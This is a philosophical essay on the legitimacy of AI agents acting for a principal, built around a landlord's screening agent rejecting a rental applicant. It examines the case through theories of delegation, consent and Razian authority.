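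Some of the panel's reasons also don't carry over to ethics. Judges read a criminal law narrowly because it is unfair to punish people for conduct that the law did not clearly forbid, but this doesn't show that the conduct was right. And when the panel called the Assistant a tool, it meant that software, "however advanced", is not a person under the act. The panel could classify the Assistant this way without considering how much of the choosing it did, which matters a great deal to whether a refusal was Ana's decision.

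A victory for Amazon would have revealed just as little about legitimacy. It would have shown that a platform can veto an agent, and platforms have commercial reasons to do so. Wu points out that Amazon runs its own agent, Buy for Me, which makes purchases on other retailers' sites. A platform that blocks an agent exercises power over the user, and that power also needs justification.

### Rights the principal lacks or cannot pass on

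John Locke, whom Pattison and colleagues cite on delegated authority, held that nobody can transfer more power than they have. He argued against absolute rulers that people have no arbitrary power over one another's lives and property, so they can't give such power to a government. Likewise, Ana can't give her agent a right to let a flat she has sold or to reject applicants because of their race, even if the agent's credentials are valid.

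Defenders of inheritance accept this. They assume that the principal is entitled to act, and Pattison and colleagues would let sites stop an agent from doing anything that would be unlawful for its principal. The reply is sound, but it makes their argument depend heavily on that assumption, because delegation can only pass on an entitlement Ana already has. One person may think an owner can refuse anyone for any lawful reason, while another thinks an owner owes every applicant a fair hearing. Both can accept that the agent inherits Ana's entitlement and still disagree about what that entitlement is.

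Some rights can be exercised only by the person who holds them. A witness can't send someone else to testify, because the court needs to question the person who saw what happened. An apology that software composes and sends without the offender's knowledge isn't the offender's apology. Voting is less clear-cut. Britain lets some voters appoint a proxy to cast their vote, but the proxy is meant to vote as the voter wishes. A voter who let software choose the candidate would give up the judgment that the vote is supposed to record.

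The defenders can treat these as exceptions because in each case the value of the act depends on who performs it, which isn't true of buying a kettle or advertising a flat. Pattison and colleagues also limit their principle to the use of content and services, and say only that it ordinarily holds. Most of what Ana's agent does can be delegated, since owners have always left such work to employees. Refusing a renewal is harder to classify. A tenant who asks to stay another month because of an illness is appealing to Ana's mercy, and an agent with no power to grant the month can't really answer the appeal.

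### Acts that are tolerable at human speed

People tolerate some liberties because nobody can use them very much. Anyone may ask a restaurant for a table, and restaurants didn't need to limit how many tables one caller could request until bots began reserving them for resale. Ana may likewise look up applicants online, and no rule limits how much she reads. If she does it herself, she will probably check only the few people she is seriously considering and stop out of boredom after a page or two. Her agent can search for every applicant and read everything it finds, including what they wrote as teenagers.

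Pattison and colleagues admit that agents can work in ways no human could. They reply that a developer can confine an agent to tasks its principal would be able and entitled to perform, and that sites may restrict agents that cause demonstrable harm.

Whether this is enough depends on what counts as a limit on the user. If lack of time and patience count, an agent that respects the user's limits can't do much of what makes it useful, since saving time is the main benefit that Pattison and colleagues claim for agents. If only rules count, the agent is free to do things that nobody thought to forbid because no person could do them. Proportional restriction is meant to cover that gap, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction and assumes that a site can impose one. The listings site's operators could limit background searches if they saw a reason to, but Ben cannot.

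### Choices the principal never made

A delegate with discretion makes decisions that the principal never considered. Ana asked her agent for reliable tenants. She did not decide that a year spent nursing a parent makes someone unreliable, and may never have thought about it. It is hard to see how the agent could be exercising her judgment on a question she never decided.

Defenders can reply that she authorized the choosing, so the choices are hers. Thomas Hobbes, another of the sources Pattison and colleagues cite, argued that a person who authorizes another to act "owns" what the other does. Ordinary business relies on much the same idea. If a manager turns down an applicant for a cleaning job, the applicant can't object that the company's director never considered the matter. Implied authority in agency law also rests on this idea.

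This is a good account of responsibility. If the agent treats Ben badly, Ana should not be able to excuse herself by saying that she never chose the criterion. But someone can own a decision in Hobbes's sense without having made it with care. Suppose owners owe applicants some honest consideration. A manager can give that consideration on a director's behalf, because they can read Ben's explanation of the missing year and change their mind. Whether the software does anything comparable depends on how it works, not on whether Ana authorized it.

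Neither analogy covers this situation. A browser doesn't choose whom to accept, so it makes no decision that its user could disown. A surrogate does make choices, but they concern the patient's own treatment, and the surrogate's task is to decide as the patient would have wanted. Ana's agent has a surrogate's discretion but uses it to make decisions about somebody else. Ana's wishes are a good standard for decisions about her own life, but Ben has no obvious reason to accept them as the standard for decisions about his.

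The condition that an agent respect its principal's limits is also hard to apply to discretionary decisions, because some of those limits concern motives. Ana would be wrong to refuse Ben out of spite. Software feels no spite, so it satisfies that limit automatically, even if it has learned from the records of spiteful landlords and rejects the same people they did. To treat Ben as well as a decent owner would, the agent has to meet a standard for its results or its procedure, and someone would have to write that standard.

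### What Ana's agent inherits

The argument does answer one complaint Ben might make, that a piece of software has no right to turn him down. The agent needs no right of its own because it acts for Ana, and she is the person to take the matter up with. The same reasoning lets the agent read the bank statements he submitted, since Ana may read them, but it doesn't permit the agent's supplier to keep copies for other purposes.

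Whether the refusal is as legitimate as Ana's own would have been is harder to assess and depends on how the agent reached its decision. Suppose Ana set a minimum income, Ben falls below it, and the agent applied the rule correctly. The refusal then counts as hers, and so does any fault in the rule. Now suppose the agent rejected Ben for his year out of work, and Ana later says she would have done the same. The agent's refusal is still as legitimate as hers would have been, but that may not help her, because if it would have been unfair for her to reject a carer on that ground, it was unfair for the agent to do so.

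In the last version, the agent ranks Ben low because of a pattern in his record that Ana can't identify. She reads his application a week later and says she would have given him the flat. Her instructions still make her answerable for what happened, and they may have made it lawful, but the agent's refusal can't inherit legitimacy from her because she would not have refused him herself. Ana also can't always tell which version she is dealing with, since she brought in the agent to avoid reading the applications.

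Even in the simplest version, with the minimum income, the argument shows only that the agent's refusal is as legitimate as a letter from Ana would have been. Her right to choose comes from owning the flat, and Ben never agreed to it.

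## Consent of the people affected

Ana authorized the agent to choose her tenants. Ben applied for the flat, perhaps without knowing that software would read his application, and the agent rejected him. He had never agreed to let it decide. If legitimate power over someone requires that person's agreement, Ana's permission was not enough to give the agent legitimate power over Ben.

### The argument from natural freedom

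The classic statement of this view is in Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), which applies it to governments. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Adults are by nature free and equal, so nobody is born under another person's authority.
2. Anyone who subjects you to their power without your agreement takes away part of that freedom.
3. If you agree to the power, you are using your freedom, and you can't complain that you have lost it.
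4. So power over you is legitimate only if you have consented to it, and only within the terms of your consent.

The first step is weaker than it looks because "naturally free" can mean two things, as Estlund (2005) points out in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*. If it means that nobody is under authority without agreeing to it, the first step repeats the conclusion. If it means only that authority needs some moral basis, that basis could be something other than consent.

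Locke was also writing about political power, which includes making laws and punishing people who break them, and Ana's agent does neither. If the fourth step covers every kind of power, the refusal of Ben's application was illegitimate, but the refusal may not need his consent if the step covers only the power to tell people what to do.

### Justifying a power and having a right over someone

Defenders of AI screening usually argue that it works well. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, explains why a consent theorist would not be satisfied with that. To justify a kind of state is to show that it is morally acceptable and worth having, against an anarchist who thinks that no state is. To show that a state is legitimate is to show that it has a right over you in particular, which depends on what has happened between you and it. (Simmons means a right to impose duties, to have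 people obey and to use force on those who don't, which is narrower than legitimacy in the sense used so far.)

Simmons compares the state to a business. A company can be efficient, generous and popular with its customers without having any right to make you a customer and bill you.

Suppose Ana's agent replies within an hour and makes fewer mistakes than a tired clerk would. Those are good reasons for agents like it to exist, but on this view they give it no rights over Ben. Since legitimacy depends on the agent's dealings with each person, it can differ from one applicant to the next. If Carla read the agent's terms and freely accepted them, the agent may have a standing with her that it lacks with Ben, even though it processed both applications the same way.

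Simmons contrasts this position with Kant's. Kant thought that nobody's rights are secure without a state, so everyone has a duty to join one, and a neighbour who stays outside wrongs the others. Simmons replies that someone who stays outside but respects other people's rights hardly threatens a society that is already secure. Whoever is right about states, Kant's argument does little to justify Ana's agent having a hold over Ben, because nobody's basic rights depend on it.

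### What makes consent valid

Consent has to be informed and voluntary. According to Stone and Mittelstadt, an informed person knows enough to reach a considered decision, and a voluntary choice requires reasonable alternatives.

*Authority and Agreement* (Owens 2026) illustrates similar conditions with a funeral. Guests ought to dress formally partly because they chose to come. But that choice binds them only if they knew about the dress code, or knew there might be one and could have found out. They must also have been able to stay away without excessive sacrifice, and must have come without being tricked or forced.

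It is hard to say how much someone needs to know for their consent to be valid, but they seem to need the facts that would matter to their decision, rather than all the facts. If you lend a friend your car, Estlund suggests, your permission probably still holds even if you didn't know the friend would change the radio station. Your permission is arguably void if you didn't know the friend has no driving licence, because a sensible lender would care about the licence but not about the radio.

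A lack of reasonable alternatives does not always make consent invalid. A patient who will die without an operation has no good alternative, yet can validly agree to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of soldiers who promise to lay down their arms if the enemy spares them. They seem bound by the promise even though the alternative was terrible.

A bad alternative is more troubling when someone exploits it. A surgeon may ask a dying patient to agree to an operation, but not to hand over a house as well. Ana's request for Ben's proof of income is like the request to operate, because she needs to know whether he can pay. If her agent also demanded access to his private messages, and he gave in because he had to move by Friday, his agreement would do much less to justify that access.

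### Silence and the man on the ship

People affected by an AI agent's actions may never have explicitly agreed to anything. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *express* consent, which a person gives in words or by a direct act such as raising a hand, from *tacit* consent, given by other actions or by doing nothing. For example, if the chair of a board meeting proposes a date and asks for objections, the members' silence counts as tacit consent.

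According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simmons counts silence as consent only if everyone understands it that way, people know how and when to object, and objecting is easy and wouldn't harm them too much. Lea Brilmayer adds that the person making the proposal must have standing to make it. If a window washer interrupts a board meeting to propose a date for the next one, the board members' silence doesn't commit them to it.

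Ana has standing to set terms for applying for her flat. If her website states that applying means accepting automated assessment, the window washer objection doesn't apply to her. It may well apply to her software supplier, if the supplier adds a line letting itself keep applicants' files and sell what it learns from them. The supplier owns no flat and has nothing to offer Ben in return, so it is odd to treat his silence as agreement to that line.

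Locke used tacit consent to explain how people could owe obedience to a government they had never expressly accepted. Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), agreed that consent was "the best and most sacred" foundation for government, but thought hardly any government had it. He argued that people can tacitly consent only if they believe the matter depends on their choice, and people born under a government generally believe they owe it allegiance by birth. He added that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages cannot really choose to leave. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would drown if he left. Staying aboard does not show that the man consents to the captain's rule.

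Unlike Hume's sleeper, Ben chose to apply. Hume allowed that the truest tacit consent comes from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. An applicant who reads a clear notice, has other flats to choose from and applies anyway is much like that foreigner. An applicant who learns about the agent from the refusal letter is closer to the sleeper, as is a tenant whose landlord brings in an agent halfway through the lease.

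Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, tries to revive tacit consent by treating it as the absence of active dissent instead of as residence. This may work better for a state, where citizens can march, petition or refuse to cooperate, than for automated screening, where an applicant who objects often has nobody to tell. If he fills in the form without complaint, he looks exactly like someone who doesn't mind.

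### Consent that nobody gave

One way around the problem is to consider *hypothetical* consent, or what Ben would have agreed to. He knows that landlords have to choose tenants somehow, and a reasonable applicant might accept automated screening if asked.

Doctors use something like hypothetical consent when they try to do what an unconscious patient would have wanted, because the patient can't answer and the decision can't wait. Ben can answer, so guessing what he would say is a poor substitute for asking him. Simmons also objects that what people ought to choose tells us about the quality of an arrangement, whereas what they did choose is a fact about their own lives that can bind them personally. A good argument that Ben should accept screening therefore supports the quality of the insurer's policies but doesn't show that he consented to them.

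Estlund offers a more ambitious alternative called *normative consent*. He argues that consent theorists apply a double standard: they count a "yes" only if it meets certain conditions, such as freedom from threats, but they count any "no", even when the person acts wrongly by refusing.

Estlund gives the example of a plane crash after which a flight attendant, trying to help the injured, tells Joe, a passenger, to do as she says. Joe refuses. His refusal is wrong, yet consent theory implies that it frees him from her authority: "lucky for Joe, he is despicable." Estlund concludes that the wrongful refusal is void, so Joe is under her authority just as if he had agreed. He would be under it even if she had never asked, provided that refusing would have been wrong.

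In Estlund's view, the attendant's authority is real because it holds even when the attendant makes some mistakes. If the attendant sends Joe for bandages when it would be slightly wiser to fetch water first, Joe should still get the bandages.

One objection is that the imaginary consent is unnecessary, because the attendant's training and the passengers' injuries already explain why Joe should obey (which is close to Joseph Raz's theory of authority). Estlund answers that those facts make it wrong to refuse consent, and that this wrongness explains the authority. Edmundson (2011) is not persuaded, and argues that theories of this kind don't share enough of the virtues of ordinary consent to establish a duty to obey the state.

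Even if the theory succeeds, it has limits that matter for Ben. Estlund accepts that some wrongful refusals still count. If you have recently lent me your car several times, I would be wrong to refuse to lend you mine for a trip to the cinema, but you still can't take it. The same is true of refusing someone's touch, where much more is at stake. But a roommate who never lets you play music eventually loses the power to forbid it. Estlund has no settled rule for telling these cases apart, but notes that in the first two, ignoring the refusal would let someone interfere with another person's body or property. Ignoring a refusal of authority only creates a duty to obey, without permitting anyone to do anything.

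Ana's request to Ben is closer to the car. She needs his permission for the agent to look through his bank statements and work history, but she doesn't need him to obey it. He might be unreasonable to refuse if he still expected her to consider him, but then she can stop considering him. She can't treat his refusal as void and open the files anyway. Nothing in a letting office is like a plane crash, either, and a person there could usually read his application instead.

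### Consent and automated decisions

Stone and Mittelstadt tested consent on automated decision systems, and found problems with both the information people have and the choices open to them.

Because of secrecy, the people affected often don't know when or how a company is using one of these systems, and they can't consent to something they don't know about. Complexity is also an obstacle, because a model may combine millions of features that depend on one another. An explanation of the whole model is therefore likely to be a simplification, and an explanation of one result may not help a non-expert much. Stone and Mittelstadt add that an informed person would arguably need to know about more than the model, including the data behind it, how it fits into the surrounding organisation and what results it is likely to give them.

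Secrecy seems to deserve more weight than complexity. Patients agree to anaesthetics without understanding the chemistry, and Estlund's car example suggests that people need only the facts that would matter to them. For Ben, those facts would probably include that software makes the decision, what records it uses, whether a person can overturn it and who keeps his data. A company could put all of that on one page. But complexity still matters if even Ana can't find out what counts against an applicant. The page then can't include a warning that a year spent nursing a parent may keep Ben from getting the flat, which he would want to know before applying.

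The lack of alternatives is harder to fix. Stone and Mittelstadt describe three ways it arises. There may be only one provider, as when a court uses a risk score on a defendant. Every provider in a sector may use automated systems. Or the providers that don't may be out of practical reach, like a school without algorithmic admissions that is too far away for a child to attend.

People with little money suffer most from this. A wealthier applicant who dislikes the screening agent can rent from an owner who charges more and interviews tenants in person, or stay in a hotel and keep looking. A poorer applicant takes whatever is available near work. As Stone and Mittelstadt point out, if legitimacy depends on consent, socially or economically marginalised people are the most likely to end up under illegitimate systems.

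They conclude that consent can, at best, legitimate only low-risk uses. When the service is unimportant, going without it is a reasonable alternative. Someone who dislikes how a restaurant's software assigns tables can eat at home, but Ben can't go without housing. For high-stakes uses, we must either accept that legitimacy may be unattainable or look for another basis for it, such as reasons everyone could accept or a vote in which each person has an equal say.

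### Dealing with an agent and taking its orders

Even a clear "yes" from Ben would need interpreting, because people can agree to different things. Owens distinguishes several of them in a study of employment. You can make a *choice* that happens to have moral consequences, as the funeral guest does. You can *consent*, which in Owens's sense means giving someone permission. You can *promise*, which puts you under an obligation. Or you can *accept agency*, which means promising to act on someone's instructions and on their behalf.

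Only the last of these gives an employer authority. A builder who promises to paint your house by June doesn't have to follow orders that aren't in the contract, but an employee has to follow orders within the limits of the job. In return, the employer takes over responsibility for what the employee does in obeying them. Owens argues that if your manager gives you a binding order to dismiss a colleague who may not deserve it, the manager has to justify the dismissal, although you are still responsible for breaking the news kindly.

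Owning something doesn't confer this kind of authority. A host can ask a guest to leave or to stay out of a room, but can't give orders as if the guest were a servant. Owens also applies the point to tenancy. A lease may be long and strict, but it normally sets out the tenant's duties in advance and gives the landlord no general power to impose new ones.

When Ben applies to Ana's agent, he may give it permission to read his documents and promise that they are genuine. He is dealing with it much as he would deal with her solicitor. He hasn't agreed to follow its instructions or to accept whatever it decides about him as correct. If it tells him to delete his social media accounts before it will continue, he may have a practical reason to do so, but no duty.

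A landlord could try to change this with a lease clause requiring the tenant to "follow all instructions from the management system." The tenant would then be agreeing to something much more like a job. If Owens is right that nobody can impose duties by command without taking responsibility for the result, Ana or whoever runs the system for her would have to answer for what the tenant did in obeying, since software can't accept blame.

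### Whether it is enough to tell Ben

Suppose Ana puts a notice at the top of the form saying "An AI system screens all applications and makes the final decision." This deals with secrecy and is better than saying nothing. But someone can know about a power without accepting it, as Hume's passenger does when he wakes and knows who is in charge of the ship.

If Ana adds a box to tick, and Ben has several other flats to try, ticking it shows that he accepts that software will judge him, so he can't fairly complain that no person read his application. He can still complain if the software confused him with somebody else or turned him down because of his race, since he didn't agree to either.

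Now suppose that every landlord within reach of his job uses a screening agent. The notice and the box are the same as before, but ticking the box now means only that he wants somewhere to live. (If the landlords also share one screening model, the same mistake could follow him from flat to flat, but his choice would be missing even if their models were all different.)

A consent theorist can argue that consent always depends on the situation of the person who gives it, so her neighbours' purchases can make Ana's agent less legitimate even though she has changed nothing. This may seem unfair to Ana, but the same can happen to an employer. If all the other employers in a town close, the one that remains has done nothing wrong, but its workers' agreement to its terms means less than it did.

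A more serious difficulty is that Ben never had an alternative to being judged by landlords, who all chose among applicants before any of them bought software. If the lack of an alternative were enough to make a power illegitimate, ordinary letting would always have been illegitimate.

Stone and Mittelstadt avoid this result by assuming that already legitimate powers need no new approval. For example, a company that screens job applicants under laws made by a legitimate government may already have all the legitimacy it needs. New approval is necessary when automation brings in a new party or changes the power itself. Ana's right to choose tenants could therefore stand without Ben's consent, as long as housing law is legitimate. But the supplier whose model determines what counts as a good tenant is a new party, and a ranking that Ana can't understand may amount to a new kind of power.

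Ana could give Ben a real choice, whatever her neighbours do, by letting any applicant ask for a person to decide instead of the agent. The option would have to be usable. If a person takes three weeks to decide and the agent lets the flat in two days, an applicant who asks for a person has in effect withdrawn.

### People who are only disappointed

A consent theorist may say that this asks too much of Ana, because we often disappoint people without needing their permission. A shop owner can decline to sell a painting to someone who badly wants it, and a person can turn down a marriage proposal without the suitor's consent. If everyone we disappoint had to agree first, nobody would be free to refuse anything, which would be a strange result for a theory based on freedom.

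Locke similarly argues that people who form a new political society don't need the agreement of those who stay out, because forming it "injures not the freedom of the rest", who are left as they were. The refusal seems to leave Ben as he was too. He had no right to the flat before he applied, and afterwards he has no new duties and can apply elsewhere.

This is a strong reply, and it fits Simmons's narrower idea of legitimacy, which concerns the right to impose duties. But Ana still has a good deal of power over Ben in Lazar's sense, since she can change his prospects and he can't change hers. A consent theorist can accept this and say that such power needs some other justification, or that her ownership of the flat is justification enough. Either way, Ben's lack of consent is not by itself an objection to the refusal.

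The reply is weaker for the agent's other acts. If the agent searches through what Ben posted as a teenager, or its supplier keeps his file and uses it to score him for other landlords, somebody gains information about him that may affect his next application. The shop owner's right to refuse to sell the painting doesn't include a right to copy the customer's address book. Ana and her supplier likewise need Ben's permission or some other right to his information for these acts, because her freedom to turn him down does not give them that right.

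A tenant who loses a home after signing a one-year lease had agreed that the lease would end after a year, so in one respect the agent has better evidence of consent from the tenant than it had from Ben. But if Ana introduced the agent six months after the tenant signed, the tenant had agreed to let a person decide about renewal, perhaps one who had already been patient about a late payment. Whether the old signature covers the new arrangement depends on whether the change is more like the radio station or the missing licence. For a tenant who chose the flat because Ana seemed reasonable, it is probably more like the missing licence.

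## The normal justification thesis and the authority of AI agents

When a police officer directs traffic at a broken light, drivers obey even though none of them agreed to. One explanation is that obeying gets them all through the junction more safely than deciding for themselves would. The philosopher Joseph Raz built a theory of authority on this idea in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). The theory appeals to anyone who defends an AI system by arguing that it works well. If Ana's agent judges applications better than people do, its competence might give it a standing with Ben that neither Ana's permission nor his own application gave it.

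### What Raz claims

Raz asked how anyone can have a duty to set aside their own judgment and follow someone else's. His answer, the *service conception*, justifies an authority by its service to the people it directs. He revised parts of it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006).

The central claim, the *normal justification thesis*, is that you normally have authority over me if I would act better on the reasons that apply to me by treating your directives as binding than by working out for myself what those reasons require. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, gives the example of Andy, who is ill and knows nothing about medicine. He is more likely to take the right drug if he follows Eboo, a doctor, so Eboo has authority over which drug he takes. Dave is also ill, but he is a doctor, and his mother, who favors folk remedies, has no authority over him. Eboo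 may have some authority over him, even if Dave knows slightly more about the illness, because Dave's worry about his own health could distort his judgment.

An authority doesn't always need expertise. It hardly matters which side of the road people drive on, as long as they all use the same one. Someone who can pick a side and enforce the choice may have authority over drivers without knowing more than they do.

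According to the *dependence thesis*, directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. Eboo should prescribe what is best for Andy, whatever the drug companies are paying. These reasons can go beyond self-interest. For example, people already have reason to pay a fair share towards the common good, and a tax system helps them do it. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) describes a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about toys still has reason to want the club to run well. The board may also consider its own administrative needs, as long as it acts mainly on the members' reasons.

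The *pre-emption thesis* describes how a directive affects someone's reasoning. If I ask you to help carry my groceries, I expect you to weigh my request against whatever else you have to do. When Mary orders her son Patrick to wash the dishes, she means him not to weigh that against playing tennis. Her order is a *pre-emptive reason*, which replaces some of his other reasons and, as Raz puts it, prevails "not by weight but by kind". Patrick may still think about tennis, but he shouldn't act on the thought. Raz compares this to a court judgment, after which the parties can't reopen the original dispute. If the directive already takes account of someone's reasons, weighing them again would count them twice.

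A directive replaces only the reasons within the authority's jurisdiction. A manager can decide which job an employee does first, but the employee can still refuse a job because it is dangerous.

Raz added an *independence condition*, under which authority also requires that acting well on the matter in question be more important than deciding for oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of government psychologists who could choose better friends for a man called Alf than he would, though it may still be better for Alf to choose his own.

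Authority of this kind varies by person and by subject. Eboo may have authority over Andy but not Dave, and it may cover Andy's medicine without extending to his career. Raz therefore doubted that states have all the authority they claim. He used "legitimate" narrowly, for an authority that people have a duty to obey.

### The track-record argument

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the standard argument against treating a reliable expert's view as just one consideration among several. The argument, which goes back to Raz and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, is that if someone reliably outperforms you, mixing your own judgment with theirs is likely to make you less accurate. Lange is concerned with beliefs, but the same reasoning applies to choices.

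Suppose Ana's agent advises her on repairs, and she has to decide 100 times whether to replace an old appliance. The agent later turns out to be right 85 times and Ana 70 times, judged by Ana's own reasons, including her duties to her tenants.

| Who was right | Choices | Ana's correct choices if she always follows the agent | Ana's correct choices if she overrides half the disagreements at random |
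|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the agent | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Only Ana | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 77.5 |

Ana and the agent disagree 35 times. If she tosses a coin each time, she can expect to lose half of the 25 choices that only the agent gets right and gain half of the 10 that only she gets right. Her expected total falls to 77.5, halfway between the agent's score and her own.

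She can beat 85 by overriding the agent selectively, if she is right in more than half of those cases. If she overrides it eight times and is right in six, her total is 85 + 6 − 2 = 89. If she is right in only three, it is 85 + 3 − 5 = 83. With perfect selection she would reach 95. She can't correct the last five because she and the agent are both wrong in those cases, which on a yes-or-no question means they gave the same answer, so no disagreement alerts her to the error.

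Across all her disagreements with the agent, Ana is right only 29% of the time, so feeling sure is not enough reason to override it. She needs a way to tell good overrides from bad ones. A fact the agent lacks, such as scorch marks she saw behind the cooker, would give her one, but her reluctance to spend the money would not.

The calculation also treats every mistake as equally bad. If the agent's 15 errors include most of the gas boiler cases, Ana should follow it on fridges and call an engineer about boilers. Raz's theory allows this, because the agent could have authority over one kind of repair and not another.

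Heidi Hurd and other critics argue that it is irrational to ignore the facts of a particular case in order to follow a rule or an authority. Raz replied that people should look out for clear mistakes and otherwise obey. For example, you can tell that a £400 bill for two coffees is wrong without adding it up. This reply works when the serious errors are also clear, but it is less reassuring about an adviser whose most serious mistakes look like good advice.

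### Believing an AI's verdict

Ana might ask her agent whether Ben will pay his rent on time, which is a question about what to believe, or whether to offer him the flat, which is a question about what to do. Philosophers call someone whose word is a reason for belief a *theoretical authority*. Raz's thesis, as stated above, concerns practical authority, which gives people reasons for action.

Lange asks when people should believe an AI system that is more accurate than they are. Lange rejects *AI Preemptionism*, the view that the output of a recognised AI authority should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim. An impressive record can make a system look infallible, so users assume it has already considered whatever they know. AI systems also shape what people see, and they lack the hesitation and visible confusion that can give away a poor human expert. (This is less of a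 problem with a system that reports its own uncertainty accurately.) Many systems also give no reasons, so a doctor who drops their own diagnostic reasoning in favour of the AI's verdict has no reasoning to replace it.

Lange's alternative is a *total evidence* view, on which the user treats the system's output as a strong reason and combines it with their own reasons. The user defers by default, but should reconsider if the question is outside the area where the system has been validated, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has information the system probably didn't use. Lange thinks few current AI systems meet the standard for deference, although some narrow medical imaging tools come close.

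This is compatible with Ana's figures. Lange's four exceptions are the kind of sign that could raise her accuracy above 85, and when none of them applies she does what a preemptionist would do. Combining evidence lowers her accuracy only if she gives her own opinion too much weight. Preemption protects people who tend to do that, but the table leaves out the loss of skill it causes. Someone who stops thinking about appliances will eventually fail to recognise the scorch marks, and Lange warns of the same loss among doctors and engineers.

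Even a forecast that everyone ought to believe doesn't determine what anyone should do. If the agent is right that Ben has a one in five chance of missing a payment, whether Ana should refuse him still depends on how much risk an owner ought to bear. Ben can also accept the forecast without having a duty to withdraw his application.

### Acts that command nobody

Raz's thesis is about directives, but many things AI agents do to other people are not directives. Ana's agent turned Ben down. It might also raise the rent on an empty flat or delete a former tenant's messages. Each act changes someone's situation without telling them to do anything. Ben can't obey a refusal, so it makes no sense to ask whether he would do better by obeying it.

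The claim that the thesis can't justify such acts by AI agents is an inference from Raz's theory, but his view of governments supports it. Governments own property, trade and employ people as well as giving orders. Hershovitz explains that Raz believed these activities need justification too, but that authority raises a special problem because it involves a duty to obey. The refusal of Ben's application resembles a government's decision not to hire someone, so it needs a different justification from the one Raz designed for commands.

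Even when the agent refuses to renew a lease, it may not be commanding anyone, because an action can create a duty without being an order. Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, contrasts a pedestrian who steps onto a crossing with a traffic officer who orders a driver to stop. Both give the driver a duty to stop, but only the officer does so by expressing an intention to impose one. Ana's agent is more like the pedestrian. The tenant has to leave because their right to stay ends with the lease.

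The agent may also issue real directives, such as assigning each household a day for the laundry room or ordering tenants to keep bicycles out of the stairwell. The laundry rota resembles the choice of which side to drive on, because any workable rota is better than repeated arguments. If the tenants manage the room better by following the agent than by negotiating, the agent may have authority over laundry days under the normal justification thesis.

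### Orders given for someone else's benefit

An agent's loyalty to its principal is a further difficulty. Under Raz's dependence thesis, an authority should act mainly on reasons that apply to the people it directs. Ana's agent gives orders to tenants, but its job is to serve Ana. A perfectly loyal agent would therefore fail to meet this requirement whenever her reasons differed from theirs.

Ana's interests and the tenants' often coincide. Ana may want the stairwell clear because it lowers her insurance premium, while the tenants need a way out in a fire. If the tenants obeyed, they would be doing what they already had reason to do, and the normal justification thesis might be met by luck. Adams would not accept that as authority, because on Adams's account someone who commands others for personal benefit, without considering them, necessarily lacks authority over them.

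An example from Thomas Christiano shows why luck seems insufficient. George opposes the Nazis, who ask him to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he would run it worse than any other candidate, and by following their orders he slows production. Since he serves his own reasons better by obeying, the thesis seems to imply that the Nazis have authority over him. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests Raz might respond that they could have the power to give George duties without having a right to rule him, but it calls crediting them with authority of any kind perverse. A defender of Raz could add that the Nazis don't base their orders on George's reasons, but this makes the dependence thesis a condition of having authority, whereas Raz stated it as a rule about how authorities should act.

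The Nazi example undermines the claim that useful orders are enough for legitimate authority, though Ana's agent is nothing like the Nazis. If the insurer dropped its discount, an agent that aimed only to lower the premium would stop protecting the stairwell. Developers could build an agent that takes tenants' reasons seriously when it sets house rules, but Ana would have to accept that it would sometimes put their reasons ahead of hers.

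### Whether software can issue a directive

On Raz's account, an authority imposes duties by expressing an intention to impose them. A language model may have no intentions, in which case a laundry rota it writes for tenants might impose no duties on them, even if they find it convenient.

Rabanos and Spaić (2026) examine this problem for laws in *The Death of the Legal Author*. They draw two practical requirements from Raz. An authority must be able to communicate its directives, and people must be able to identify what those directives require without weighing the underlying reasons again. A clear message from an agent can meet both requirements. Rabanos and Spaić add that an authority must be able to issue directives in the first place, which many legal philosophers think requires intention. They argue that language models produce legal texts without intention, and take this as evidence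 that law can be created without it.

One of Rabanos and Spaić's examples comes from Porto Alegre, Brazil, where a councillor used a 49-word prompt to have ChatGPT write an entire law, which the city council adopted. The councillor revealed this in 2023. The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the council voted for the text. Rabanos and Spaić note that a body with many members shows its intention through a procedure rather than a state of mind, and the council followed a procedure here.

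Ana could do something similar by announcing that the agent's house rules are hers. The tenants would then receive directives from a person who intends to bind them, even if she has never read the rota. This helps explain how there can be a directive, but any authority behind it would be Ana's, and it would depend on whether tenants do better by following rules she adopts without reading.

### Competence and the right to command

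Many people's first objection to Raz is that being good at something doesn't entitle anyone to give orders about it. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, rejects the normal justification thesis both as a reason for a person to accept another's authority and as a test of a state's legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt's example of taking over a friend's finances illustrates the same objection.

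A defender of Raz has two replies to the example. First, a friend who takes over your bank account isn't giving you directives, so the thesis wouldn't license the takeover even if it made the friend's instructions binding. Second, people may have good reason to run their own finances, even badly, in which case the independence condition isn't met. But if the second reply applied whenever an expert's authority seemed unwelcome, the condition would only record our intuitions, not explain them.

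Stephen Darwall objects that authority includes a right to demand compliance and to hold people to account, but a financial adviser has neither right. A client would do better by following the adviser's instructions, but if the client ignores them, the adviser can't complain of having been wronged. Raz replied that a person can have a duty to follow directives without owing it to whoever issues them. He could also say that the adviser only makes conditional recommendations, since nobody has to pursue wealth. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) argues that Raz's reply seems to depend on two principles about knowledge.

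Raz's distinction between a duty and a right to demand that someone fulfill it saves the thesis but makes it less useful to people who run AI agents. Tenants might have a duty to follow the laundry rota, but Ana would need a further justification to fine a tenant who ignored it. The reply also does not address Simmons's distinction between a good arrangement and a right over a particular person.

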